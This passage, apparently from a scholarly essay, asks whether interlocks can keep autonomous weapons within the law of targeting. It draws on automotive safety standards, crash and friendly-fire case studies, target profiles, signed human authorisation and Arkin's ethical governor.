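Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. When a test reveals a new danger, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and if they change the function to handle it safely, the scenario moves to area 1. They can estimate the risk in area 2 directly. For area 3 they need statistical evidence from tests because they cannot list unknown scenarios, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes this explicit treatment of unknown and unsafe scenarios as the novel part of SOTIF. Koopman and Widen are more doubtful, observing that the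 standard still depends on the assumption that developers can complete the specification well enough before the cars go on sale.

Crash records suggest that area 3 can be large. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) sorts crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four categories. Half involved possible false detections, in which a car braked for an obstacle that was not there and the vehicle behind ran into it. Another 33% followed unexpected actions by other people, 10% involved missed detections, and 7% involved planning mistakes. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the last two categories. If so, 83% of the crashes were of kinds discovered only on public roads. The figure is uncertain because she labels the largest category "possible" false detections.

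She recommends testing weapons physically on ranges, because a simulator may never reveal failures that its programmers did not think of. Range tests would help catch errors such as missed vehicles and phantom obstacles. They would help less with errors about legal status, because the people on the range are actors or dummies whose status the testers assigned.

### Why nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like

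Developers cannot simply close the gaps by writing a better specification. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, a 2012 paper by Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car-parts supplier Bosch, examined how well the malfunction standard suited cars that perceive their surroundings. According to Salay and colleagues, the paper notes that ISO 26262 assumes engineers fully specify what each component should do and then check the component against that specification. It adds that perception may break this assumption because it may be "inherently unspecifiable".

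Recognising a pedestrian is the standard example. An engineer might first define one as an upright shape between one and two metres tall that has two legs and moves at walking pace. This definition excludes a wheelchair user, a toddler and a woman whose legs are hidden behind a bicycle, and includes a shop-window dummy on a trolley. Each change to the definition creates new exceptions. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that people cannot fully define such categories by rules and also need examples, which may be why machine learning recognises pedestrians better than hand-written code does.

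A set of examples is not a specification, however. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that a specification covers a potentially infinite set of cases, whereas a training set covers only the cases in it. A trained network fits its training set more or less by construction, so the fit doesn't show how the network will perform on new streets. The developers can still state the top-level requirement, "identify pedestrians", and trace it to the hazard, but they can't specify what identifies a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

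Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the same obstacle from the side of mathematical proof. To verify a system, an engineer needs a model of the system *M*, a model of its environment *E* and a property Φ, and tries to prove

*M* ∥ *E* ⊨ Φ

A proof must show that the system always has the property Φ when running in its environment, so someone must first write Φ in mathematical terms. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a software toolkit for testing such systems, calls a formal specification for perception "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

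The toolkit avoids the problem by checking the whole vehicle instead of the perception component. A rule such as "never come within two metres of a pedestrian" is easy to check in a simulator, because the simulator has every pedestrian's exact position. Engineers could test a weapon the same way, by giving every simulated person a legal status and counting the unlawful attacks. But an interlock has to work outside the simulator. ISO points out that a complete and correct scene exists only in simulation, and that a vehicle on the road has only the incomplete and possibly wrong scene its sensors provide.

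An interlock can enforce a partial specification. Salay and colleagues suggest that if every pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, a filter can reject any taller "pedestrian" that the network reports. On a weapon, a similar filter could reject a "tank" the size of a bicycle. Such filters remove absurd errors but leave plausible ones, since a height filter cannot distinguish a soldier from a man of the same height who is not a soldier.

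A lawful target is also harder to specify than a pedestrian because the fact that determines whether a target is lawful may be invisible to everyone present. Almost anyone who sees a pedestrian clearly will recognise one, so examples are easy to label.

### Tempe, March 2018

Several insufficiencies acted together in a 2018 crash involving a vehicle with no broken parts. At about 10 p.m. on March 18, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the order of events in its November 2019 report.

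| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The lidar, a laser range-finder, detected her, and the system classified her as an unknown object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classified her as unknown again, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
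| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the lane and detected an imminent collision, but held back from braking |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alarm and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

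In the terms of ISO 21448, which did not yet exist, the failure to classify the pedestrian was a performance insufficiency. Several design decisions made it worse. Uber's engineers had not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, which is an insufficiency of specification. Whenever the system changed its classification of an object, it also stopped using the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Uber had deliberately added the one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms were making the cars brake for no reason. The company had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the experimental system was driving.

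The NTSB's probable cause included the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was watching her phone. The board also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency. ISO would call the operator's inattention foreseeable indirect misuse. It did not cause the system to misjudge Herzberg, but it removed the last safeguard against that error.

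A simpler device that braked hard for any solid object in the lane might have saved Herzberg's life. It would have acted about a second and a half before the impact, and the car would have hit her much more slowly or not at all. Such a device does not need to classify the object as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a sofa, because the car should avoid hitting any of them. Its rule requires only positions and speeds, which an interlock can handle.

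A car can treat every unknown object as something to avoid, which causes some needless braking. Weapon designers cannot copy this approach. A weapon that treated every uncertain object as protected would be safe in the same way, but it would still have to decide at some point that an object's identification is certain enough for an attack, and that decision depends on what the object is.

### Which of these hazards an interlock catches

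The table sorts five example hazards of a weapon. The first two are the kind ISO 26262 addresses, and the others are mostly the kind ISO 21448 addresses.

| What happens | Type of hazard | Does an interlock catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning puts a stray signal on the arming line | Malfunction with an outside cause | Yes, if the interlock waits for a pattern that lightning almost never produces |
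| A switch in the firing circuit sticks closed | Malfunction | Yes, if a second, independent switch is still open |
| The network labels a farmer with a hoe as a soldier with a rifle | Performance insufficiency | Only if another condition, such as the map area, happens to block the attack |
| The specification has a category for enemy soldiers but none for unconscious ones | Insufficiency of specification | No, because the interlock's designers worked from the same specification |
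| A barracks has become a school since an officer put it on the target list | Insufficiency of specification if nobody required a fresh check, otherwise a performance insufficiency or a human error | Only if the interlock refuses old target data or receives the news |

Nuclear surety deals with the first two rows, through the unique signal and the second strong link.

The last row shows that an interlock can partly address functional insufficiencies. A device could reject any target that nobody has verified in the past 24 hours, which needs only a clock and the date of the last verification. This would stop a missile from relying on a list that is years out of date, though it would not show that the person who verified the target looked carefully.

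An interlock can also block attacks under known triggering conditions. If tests show that a network makes most of its mistakes when the sun is low and in front of the camera, an interlock can compute the sun's position and block the attack at those times. ISO 21448 includes restrictions of this kind among its countermeasures. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless system has to enforce its own operating limits because no driver is there to do so. A map box enforces such a limit on a weapon.

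An interlock can therefore guard against a functional insufficiency as well as a malfunction, if somebody has identified the triggering condition and the device can sense it. The low sun meets both requirements. A soldier's loss of consciousness behind a wall does not meet the second, because a drone may get the same readings from a conscious man. Interlocks cannot be designed for the hazards in area 3, because nobody has identified their triggering conditions.

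### Two aircraft and a Patriot battery

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that classifies what its radar detects and recommends or carries out an engagement. It followed programmed criteria, so these cases show that the problem can arise without machine learning. The law of targeting does not protect friendly forces as such, but both shootdowns still involved misidentifying the target.

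On the night of March 22–23, a Patriot crew fired at a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. According to a summary of the Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in May 2004, Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

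The board found that the classification criteria were a contributory factor. They were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The computer had applied its criteria correctly, so this was an insufficiency of specification. The triggering condition was an aircraft that happened to descend in a way and at a place that matched the criteria.

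Equipment faults also mattered. The Tornado's transponder should have answered a coded radio query and identified the aircraft as friendly. It did not answer, and the board judged that it had probably failed without any warning to the aircrew. The Patriot battery was also missing communications equipment, which was still in transit from the United States, so its crew had less information about the surrounding airspace. The inquiry also criticised the Patriot crew's training, which had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms.

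The transponder works like an interlock, since a friendly reply should block the attack. But while a nuclear strong link keeps blocking if a cable goes dead, the failure of the transponder's power supply removed the one signal that would have stopped the missile. Designers cannot simply reverse the arrangement, because an enemy aircraft will not transmit a signal that identifies it as hostile.

On April 2, another Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. The American investigation found that the Patriot system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly, as it had in earlier exercises, and that operators had trained to trust a largely automatic system.

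A working transponder would probably have saved the Tornado. Tighter criteria might also have saved it, even with the transponder dead. Analysts who looked only for broken parts would have seen the need to fix the transponder but not the need to tighten the criteria.

### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at Kabul airport, an American drone crew fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul. The crew and analysts had followed the car for about eight hours and believed that its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

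The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and in November 2021 attributed it to execution errors, combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The planners had intelligence about a white Toyota and interpreted Ahmadi's actions that day in light of it. He also found that the video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer could easily miss it.

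People with hours of good video mistook an innocent man for a bomber. No sensor malfunctioned, and no learned component chose the target. An interlock that checked the location, the arming switch and an authorised officer's approval would have allowed the missile launch.

Said concluded that nobody had broken the law of war, because those involved had honestly believed they faced an imminent threat. But Ahmadi was a civilian who had taken no part in hostilities. The case fits the earlier distinction between the truth about a target and what a reasonable attacker could believe about it. If a designer promised only that a weapon would attack as lawfully as a reasonable attacker would, the designer could count the Kabul strike as a success, at least on Said's findings.

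### Does a car standard suit a weapon?

ISO wrote both standards for products that are not supposed to hurt anyone. ISO 26262 defines harm as physical injury or damage to people, and ISO 21448 uses the same idea of risk. Applied literally to a weapon, that definition would make every successful attack a hazard. A weapon designer would have to replace it with something like "an attack on anyone or anything that is not a lawful target", which would make the law of armed conflict part of the safety requirement.

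Car engineers can largely separate law from safety, because a crash does damage whoever had right of way. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the standard, put compliance with driving laws outside its scope unless breaking them could create a safety hazard. The scope of the published edition no longer contains that wording. Law and safety can still overlap. Koopman and Widen describe an American recall of a driving system that worked as specified but broke the law, because its makers had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour.

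Monitoring after the sale also works less well for weapons than for cars. Under ISO 21448, carmakers are expected to watch for incidents and correct the problems they find, and a crash is hard to overlook. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon maintained for more than two weeks that it had hit a terrorist, and admitted the mistake only after journalists had investigated. If a weapon's users record an unlawful attack as a success, the scenario stays in area 3, among the unknown hazards, and nobody corrects the weapon.

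An opposing army will also look for a weapon's triggering conditions and create them on purpose, so the weapon's unknown hazardous scenarios could increase even after years of faultless tests. A car's developers can hope to meet most of the important triggering conditions by driving long enough, because nobody arranges for low sun to blind the car's camera.

A more sceptical objection is that armed forces do not need to learn any of this from a car standard. American weapons programmes already follow MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's standard practice for system safety. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. This definition does not require a malfunction, so a dangerous design counts even if every part works. The standard also ranks software by how much control it has over dangerous functions, and requires more thorough checks of software with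 more control.

*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) tries to apply this standard to machine learning for the US Navy. Its example is an invented system of two robots that carry hazardous packages to one intended recipient. The robots closely resemble guided missiles. They follow satellite waypoints for most of the way, and then a neural network steers them towards the recipient, in streets where other people look very similar in profile. Giving a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap, the most severe category.

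Navy safety engineers can therefore treat a misidentified person as a mishap without relying on ISO. But if software could cause a catastrophe and acts autonomously or nearly so, their standard requires its most demanding level of checks, including an analysis of the code itself. Nagy and Sivapragasam consider this analysis probably impossible for a learned component and call the result a considerable gap in software safety. They recommend reducing the component's autonomy, for example by adding redundant safeguards, so that it falls into a less demanding category. An interlock could help provide such a safeguard, but if it does not check who the recipient is, it may do more to reduce the required checks than to protect the recipient.

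The military definitions also leave some doubt about intent. MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap in terms of "unintentional" death, injury or damage. Directive 3000.09 similarly aims to reduce unintended engagements, meaning those that hit people or objects the operators did not intend as targets. But the Kabul crew meant to hit Ahmadi, and an officer who sends a drone to attack enemy soldiers has, in one sense, also intended the attack on the unconscious one. Whether such deaths count as mishaps or unintended engagements depends on how the analyst describes the intention. ISO 21448 avoids this question because the standard covers the function's effects in the world and expressly allows that the intended function may be the source of the danger.

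The distinction between a performance insufficiency and a missing specification shows who has to act. More training images may reduce a performance insufficiency, but they cannot supply a legal category that nobody specified. Lawyers and commanders have to notice the omission, and then engineers have to find out whether any sensor can detect that category. The idea of a triggering condition also gives testers something definite to search for.

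No defence ministry appears to have publicly adopted ISO 21448, or its two types of insufficiency, as a requirement for weapons. Directive 3000.09 already contains part of the idea, since its list of causes of failure ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield", which fairly describes area 3. The method has begun to spread beyond cars. ISO is drafting an equivalent for diggers and bulldozers, *Earth moving machinery — Safety of the intended functionality*. As with cars, the danger is that these machines hit somebody, so their designers, unlike those of weapons, will not have to specify whom they may hit.

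## Can a narrower condition or a human authorisation take the place of lawfulness?

An interlock might be able to use a condition that only lawful targets meet, even if many lawful targets fail it. The engineer would then not have to specify exactly what the weapon may lawfully hit. Similarly, a shop that sells alcohol only to people who show a passport turns away many adults but serves hardly any children.

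The other option is to leave the legal question to a person and have the interlock check only that the person approved the specific target. Nuclear weapon designers did something similar when they had a person signal intent to the bomb.

### A rule that errs on one side only

A rule encodes lawfulness if *f*(*s*(*w*)) = *C*(*w*). The more modest standard is

*f*(*s*(*w*)) ≤ *C*(*w*)

for every state *w* in which the weapon might operate. Both sides are either 0 or 1, so the inequality means that every attack the rule permits is lawful. It puts no limit on how many lawful attacks the rule blocks. A measurable condition that stands in for lawfulness and meets this standard is a one-sided proxy.

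Even if no interlock can encode lawfulness, one might still prevent every unlawful attack by enforcing a stricter condition, as Schneider's monitors do with information leaks. The four-step argument does not rule this out. It needs a stronger third premise, that no measurable condition excludes every unlawful attack and also permits enough lawful ones to make the weapon worth having.

Whether that is true depends on the target. A one-sided rule must block any reading that an unlawful situation can produce, even if a lawful one can produce it too. It can therefore permit only the readings that lawful situations alone produce. In the district with 50 fighters and 950 civilians, the camera recorded only whether a person was visibly armed. Some civilians were armed and the rest were not, so a one-sided rule would have to block both readings, and the weapon would never fire.

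The inequality has to hold only for situations that could arise where and when a commander uses the weapon, so a condition that is a poor proxy for lawfulness in a busy harbour may be a good one in the open ocean.

### Machines that target machines

Canning, a US Navy engineer, gave an early version of this reply in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a 2006 presentation. He complained that existing practice "welded" a human operator to each armed unmanned system, which made large numbers of them too expensive. He proposed to "let the machines target other machines". A weapon would automatically find and destroy the enemy's weapons, and an operator would take control whenever the target was a person. He argued that the Navy already had a precedent in several weapons that aim at "either the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer".

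The arrow is the easier case. Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences, and it can search, track, fire and cease fire without an operator. Its radar measures where an object is and how fast it is moving. Let **r** be the object's position relative to the ship and **v** its relative velocity. If it keeps a straight course, its closest distance to the ship will be

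*d* = |**r** × **v**| / |**v**|

A simple version of the rule would permit fire if the object is approaching, its speed is above one limit and *d* is below another. An interlock can easily compute this in time. A missile four kilometres away that flies at 300 metres per second will arrive in about 13 seconds, and the calculation takes a tiny fraction of that.

The rule picks out almost only military objects, because very few civilian objects fly fast and straight at a warship. An anti-ship missile has nobody on board, and it cannot surrender or change its use in its last 13 seconds. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper gun have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than later autonomous weapons.

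But the rule describes a movement, and things other than missiles can move that way. Phalanx is also meant to engage aircraft. During an exercise in June 1996, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected and survived. In a war, a pilot trying to ditch a damaged plane near a ship might produce a track that meets the rule. Even when the target is lawful, the attack may be unlawful because of where stray bullets land or, over a city, where the missile's wreckage falls.

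### Radars and ships

An anti-radiation missile homes on radio pulses from a radar. It can measure their frequency, their length and the interval between them, and compare these with stored values. For radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, a match is a good proxy for a lawful target, since hardly anybody uses such radars for anything else. The pulses are also current evidence, unlike an old target list.

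The proxy is much weaker for radars that search the sky, because airports and weather services have them too. For more than a decade, meteorologists in Norman, Oklahoma, studied storms with a SPY-1 antenna, a type built for the Navy's Aegis warships. A missile that checked only the frequency could have mistaken that weather radar for a warship's. Civilian radars can also become military objectives. If an air force uses an airport's radar to direct its fighters, the radar may be a lawful target, but its pulses need not change when that use starts or stops. An enemy could also put a transmitter that imitates a missile radar on the roof of a hospital.

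Naval mines can detect the sound of a ship's engines and propellers, its magnetic field or the change in water pressure as it passes. CAPTOR, a mine the US Navy deployed from 1979 to 2000, launched a homing torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine and ignored surface ships. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves*, explain why such a signature is almost enough to identify a lawful target. Few civilian submarines match a military one in size or sound, and most of those stay around oil rigs and undersea cables. Sonar and radar also distinguish military from civilian vessels better than cameras and other sensors distinguish targets on land.

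They still find four difficulties:

- A warship may belong to a neutral country. Some fleets have distinctive signatures, but knowing that a ship carries guns, or what class it belongs to, doesn't always reveal whose it is.
- An enemy warship may have surrendered. Its crew can show this with flags, lights or a change in posture, and none of these need alter the sound of its engines.
- A warship may be too badly damaged to fight or even to signal surrender.
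- A merchant ship may or may not be carrying enemy troops, which its engine noise does not reveal.

A mine that identifies ships by sound might also attack a hospital ship. The Geneva Conventions require hospital ships to be painted white with large red crosses, which a microphone cannot detect. The US Navy converted its two hospital ships, *Mercy* and *Comfort*, from oil tankers. A mine set to detect a particular destroyer would be unlikely to detonate near either ship, but a mine meant for the enemy's supply tankers might.

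Sparrow and Lucas suggest a stricter proxy, which is to attack only vessels that are firing weapons. This would spare neutral warships and most ships that have surrendered or can no longer fight. But a mine that waits for a warship to open fire will let most of the fleet pass, and Sparrow and Lucas accept that the proxy would greatly reduce the weapon's military value, especially for keeping an enemy out of an area.

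### Target profiles

Richard Moyes's *Target profiles*, a discussion paper published by the British non-profit organisation Article 36 in August 2019, defines a target profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. In the notation used here, it is the set of readings for which *f* = 1.

Moyes contrasts the profile with the set of things the designers meant to hit. One type of anti-personnel mine, for example, explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms. Its designers intended it for enemy soldiers, but the profile also includes children, sheep and cars. An anti-vehicle mine that needs more than 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, which excludes most people on foot but not school buses. Designers can narrow a profile, but the weapon will then miss intended targets whose signals don't match it closely enough. If they leave it crude, commanders need stricter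 control over where people use the weapon.

As in the district example, the risk also depends on the surroundings. A weapon that attacks any vehicle with a warm engine could be acceptable in an empty desert and unlawful on a motorway, so Moyes wants commanders to know everything that matches a target profile, including things nobody meant to attack. This is difficult when the profile is built by machine learning, because a person may see no resemblance between its false alarms and real targets.

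Moyes is cautious about starting with a broad target profile and subtracting protected things, such as a profile that covers any vehicle with a warm engine unless it has a red cross. An ambulance may be an ordinary van with its markings hidden by mud. Civilians have to display the right signal to be excluded, although the law protects them without one. Commanders might also use the weapon in riskier places because they trust the exception to work. Moyes is more comfortable with a ship's missile defence that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, because the surroundings are simpler and radar can easily detect aircraft. Even there, he suggests, operators should not count on the exception when they estimate the harm to civilians.

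A one-sided rule has to instead block everything by default and permit only readings that designers have good reason to think no protected person or object will produce.

### Why the ICRC separates objects from people

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) recommends a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons from targeting people and restrict all others to objects that are military by nature. It reports that current practice is already close to this, with armed forces typically using such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually with no civilians present and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Operators and the absence of civilians may have prevented many mistakes, so the good record of these weapons is weaker evidence for their target profiles than it seems.

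The main legal reason for the distinction is timing. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know which object will trigger it, or exactly when. The ICRC concludes that the user must be able to judge every possible attack in advance, and that this is possible only for targets whose legal status is likely to stay the same until the strike. For example, a fighter jet will probably remain a military objective, but a lorry that an army has borrowed to carry troops is one only while the army is using it.

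A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a target's status changes at random at an average rate λ. The chance that it has changed at least once after a time *t* is

1 − *e*^(−λ*t*)

The rates that follow are invented. If a military radar stops being a lawful target on average once in 1,000 hours, there is about a 1% risk that it is no longer lawful when a weapon attacks after circling for ten hours. If a soldier in heavy fighting is wounded or surrenders on average once in two hours, the risk is 22% after only half an hour.

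The ICRC also argues that military objects are easier to recognise than people. A weapon keyed to the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one meant to attack soldiers' utility trucks may attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because Belgium and France treat it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

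Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) also calls for a ban on weapons that target people directly. Moyes argues for such a ban partly on moral grounds, because he objects to reducing a person to a few data points and killing them on that basis. That objection would still apply if the profile were perfectly accurate. A reader can accept the narrower argument about interlocks without sharing his view.

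Objects and people are hard to separate as targets. Tanks and warships have crews, and on one slide Canning quotes a military lawyer who saw no legal difference, in many situations, between targeting a gun and targeting the person holding it. Canning hoped that an enemy whose weapon became the target would put it down and live. But the unconscious soldier behind the wall cannot put down his rifle, and a weapon that fires at the rifle may kill him.

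"Military by nature" is also a legal category, and an interlock still needs a signal for it. A few numbers describe an incoming missile or a radar pulse, but recognising a tank half hidden by trees usually takes a trained network, so the interlock would again be checking only the network's score. The interlock also could not distinguish a tank in service from one in a museum. The ICRC itself says users may classify such objects in advance only "to some extent", because destroying one must still offer a definite military advantage at the time.

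The best candidate for a one-sided proxy for people is probably the firing of a weapon, which sensors can locate by its flash and sound. Someone shooting at soldiers has usually lost any protection from attack, but a person firing a weapon may also be a civilian acting in self-defence, a police officer or a wedding guest. On July 1, 2002, an American gunship attacked villages in the Afghan province of Uruzgan where wedding guests had been firing into the air. The Afghan government said 48 civilians died. American officers maintained that anti-aircraft guns had fired at their planes. The proxy also becomes unreliable quickly, because a gunman may be wounded a second after his last shot.

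### Letting a person decide

The second reply gives up on measuring the target's status. A commander decides that a particular target is lawful and sends the weapon a message with its position **x**₀ and the times *t*₁ and *t*₂ between which it may attack. The commander's computer adds a digital signature, a number calculated from the message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can practically forge one. The interlock closes the firing circuit only if

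- the signature is valid;
- the current time lies between *t*₁ and *t*₂; and
- the measured aim point **x** satisfies |**x** − **x**₀| ≤ *d*, where *d* is a small distance.

This condition passes all three tests for enforceability. Engineers can write it down in advance, a small device can compute it in time, and the signals correspond to authorisation as long as the key stays secret and the position reading is right. The authorisation is more like the code for a permissive action link than the unique signal, because an enemy would try to forge it.

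The guarantee is valuable. The drone in the original example had an arming switch, but the operator approved a mission rather than a target. Under the new condition, if the network labels a farmer as a soldier, the drone does not attack unless a commander has approved an attack at the farmer's position. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) points out that an autonomous weapon has a direct path from identifying a target to attacking it, so a false identification can kill at once. The authorisation interrupts that path, and the signed message records who approved what.

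A human authorisation can take the place of lawfulness as the interlock's condition partly because it makes the weapon less autonomous. Moyes distinguishes weapons that apply force to a "what", meaning whatever matches a profile, from those that apply it to a "where and when" that a person has chosen, as with ordinary artillery. Requiring authorisation moves the drone towards the second group. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes systems that only lock on to targets people have already chosen. Someone who wanted the drone because it could find its own targets may feel that requiring authorisation defeats its purpose.

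A commander could leave the weapon more autonomy by authorising "any tank in this valley before noon". The interlock can check that message too, but the commander has judged only a class of targets, and the network picks the object to attack. Lawyers disagree about whether this is enough. The law forbids attacks not directed at a "specific military objective". According to SIPRI (2023), some argue that a class of targets can count as one, while others do not accept this for weapons with preprogrammed target profiles.

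### What the authorisation leaves open

The interlock guarantees that somebody approved the target, but not that the approval was right. On July 3, 1988, the captain of the American cruiser *Vincennes* authorised firing at what he believed was an Iranian fighter descending towards his ship. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that it was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. An interlock that checked the captain's authorisation would have allowed the launch, and the missiles hit the aircraft he had chosen. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, draws lessons about how people and machines interact from this case and the shootdowns of two other airliners, over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

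A person who approves a network's suggestions may add little protection. In the district example, the camera flagged 45 fighters and an average of 47.5 civilians. If an officer reviews each one and rejects 90% of the civilians and 10% of the fighters, about 10% of the approved targets will be civilians. If the officer is in a hurry and rejects only half of the civilians, that share rises to 37%. The signatures are valid either way, so the interlock cannot distinguish a careful review from a hurried one. *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (Guyot and Moyes, 2026) calls on states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until there are international rules to prevent such systems from becoming the primary basis for life-and-death decisions.

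Sparrow and Lucas doubt that it would be easier to build a system that requests approval only in uncertain cases. Such a system would have to estimate the risk that a target is unlawful, which may be as hard as identifying the target. It would also need a radio link. A submarine that transmits an image to its base may reveal its position, and an enemy can jam a drone's link. Armed forces want autonomous weapons largely for situations in which communication is dangerous or impossible, which is also when a fresh authorisation is hardest to get.

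A weapon may also strike something the commander did not intend to hit. On May 7, 1999, an American bomber attacked a building in Belgrade that planners had identified as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombs hit the given coordinates, but the building was the Chinese embassy, and three people died. A device that compared the aim point with the authorised position would have found a match. The position reading may also be wrong. The ICRC notes that an enemy can send false satellite signals or use smoke against laser guidance. Moving targets are harder still. If a lorry enters a tunnel and two similar ones come out, the tracker may follow the wrong one while the signed message stays the same.

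Finally, the facts may change after a human approves the target. On April 12, 1999, a NATO aircraft launched a guided missile at a railway bridge in Grdelica, Serbia, and a passenger train reached the bridge just before the missile did. At least ten people died. At the invented rate for a soldier in heavy fighting, the chance that he is wounded or surrenders during a 30-second flight is about 0.4%, compared with 22% over half an hour. Approving each target shortly before launch therefore removes most, but not all, of this risk. Sparrow and Lucas consider a ship that surrenders after a submarine has launched a torpedo at it, and call its destruction a tragedy but not a crime. They are less sure about a weapon that attacks days after its release.

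Designers can shorten the remaining gap by giving the authorisation an early expiry time or requiring the commander to renew it until the last moment. The ICRC also wants users to be able to switch the weapon off in time. But if the weapon aborts its attack whenever the communications link fails, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link. If it continues, the last approval may be out of date.

These gaps matter less in the nuclear case, because Walske's limits apply only to unintended detonations, whereas an unlawful attack is still unlawful when the commander intended it.

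### How far the replies limit the argument

The first reply shows that the argument does not hold for every class of target. For missiles flying at a ship on the open sea, an interlock can enforce a short physical rule that permits most of the attacks its users want and very few unlawful ones. The rule has exceptions, as the *Yūgiri* case showed, but engineers can study and bound them. Submarines in deep water and radars that guide missiles are the next best suited to such a rule. Search radars and merchant ships are much less suited to one, and it is close to unworkable for bridges and lorries, which become military objectives through their use.

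The argument is strongest when the targets are people. Every proxy anyone has proposed for a lawful human target either covers some people whom the law protects or excludes so many lawful targets that few armies would want the weapon.

The second reply, human authorisation, works for any class of target, including people. It guarantees that a person has made the decision, which may matter a great deal for responsibility, but the chance of an unlawful attack still depends on how well that person decides. Combining the two replies would work better than using either alone. An interlock could require both an approved position and the pulses of a missile radar at that position, which would have prevented the strike on the Chinese embassy. However, a person lying behind a wall gives off no comparable second signal that an interlock could require.

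## Can the law of targeting be written as rules that a machine checks?

Narrower conditions and human approvals leave people to apply the law. A bolder reply to the argument is that programmers could write the law of targeting as rules and have a machine check each attack against them before firing.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, published the best-known design of this kind in 2007. The abstract, which appears in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), describes a system to keep a robot's lethal actions within the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are an armed force's own orders about when its members may fire. The main safeguard is the "ethical governor", named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It is an interlock that checks legal rules instead of location and time. It sits between the software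 that proposes an attack and the weapons that would carry it out, and it blocks any proposal that breaks a rule.

*Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* (Schneier, 2008) quotes the report's description of its first steps as "very preliminary". By 2009, Arkin's laboratory had a prototype running in a simulated drone.

### How the ethical governor decides

The governor's rules are either prohibitions or obligations. One prohibition in the prototype applies if the robot has "discriminated" a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. "Discriminated" means that the robot's perceptual system has identified the target with enough certainty. The obligations come from the rules of engagement, and one is to attack enemy convoys.

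As Communications of the ACM explains, the governor looks for a human-generated obligation to attack and for any active prohibition against it. The prototype adds a test of certainty and a test of civilian harm, so the full condition for an attack is

*D* ∧ ¬*F*₁ ∧ … ∧ ¬*F*ₘ ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ) ∧ *P*

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". *D* is true if the robot has discriminated the target, each *F* is true if the attack would violate that prohibition, each *O* is true if that obligation applies, and *P* is true if the expected civilian harm is acceptable.

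The governor is stricter than the law in one respect, because it blocks even a lawful attack unless an order calls for it. The law permits attacks on military objectives but rarely requires them.

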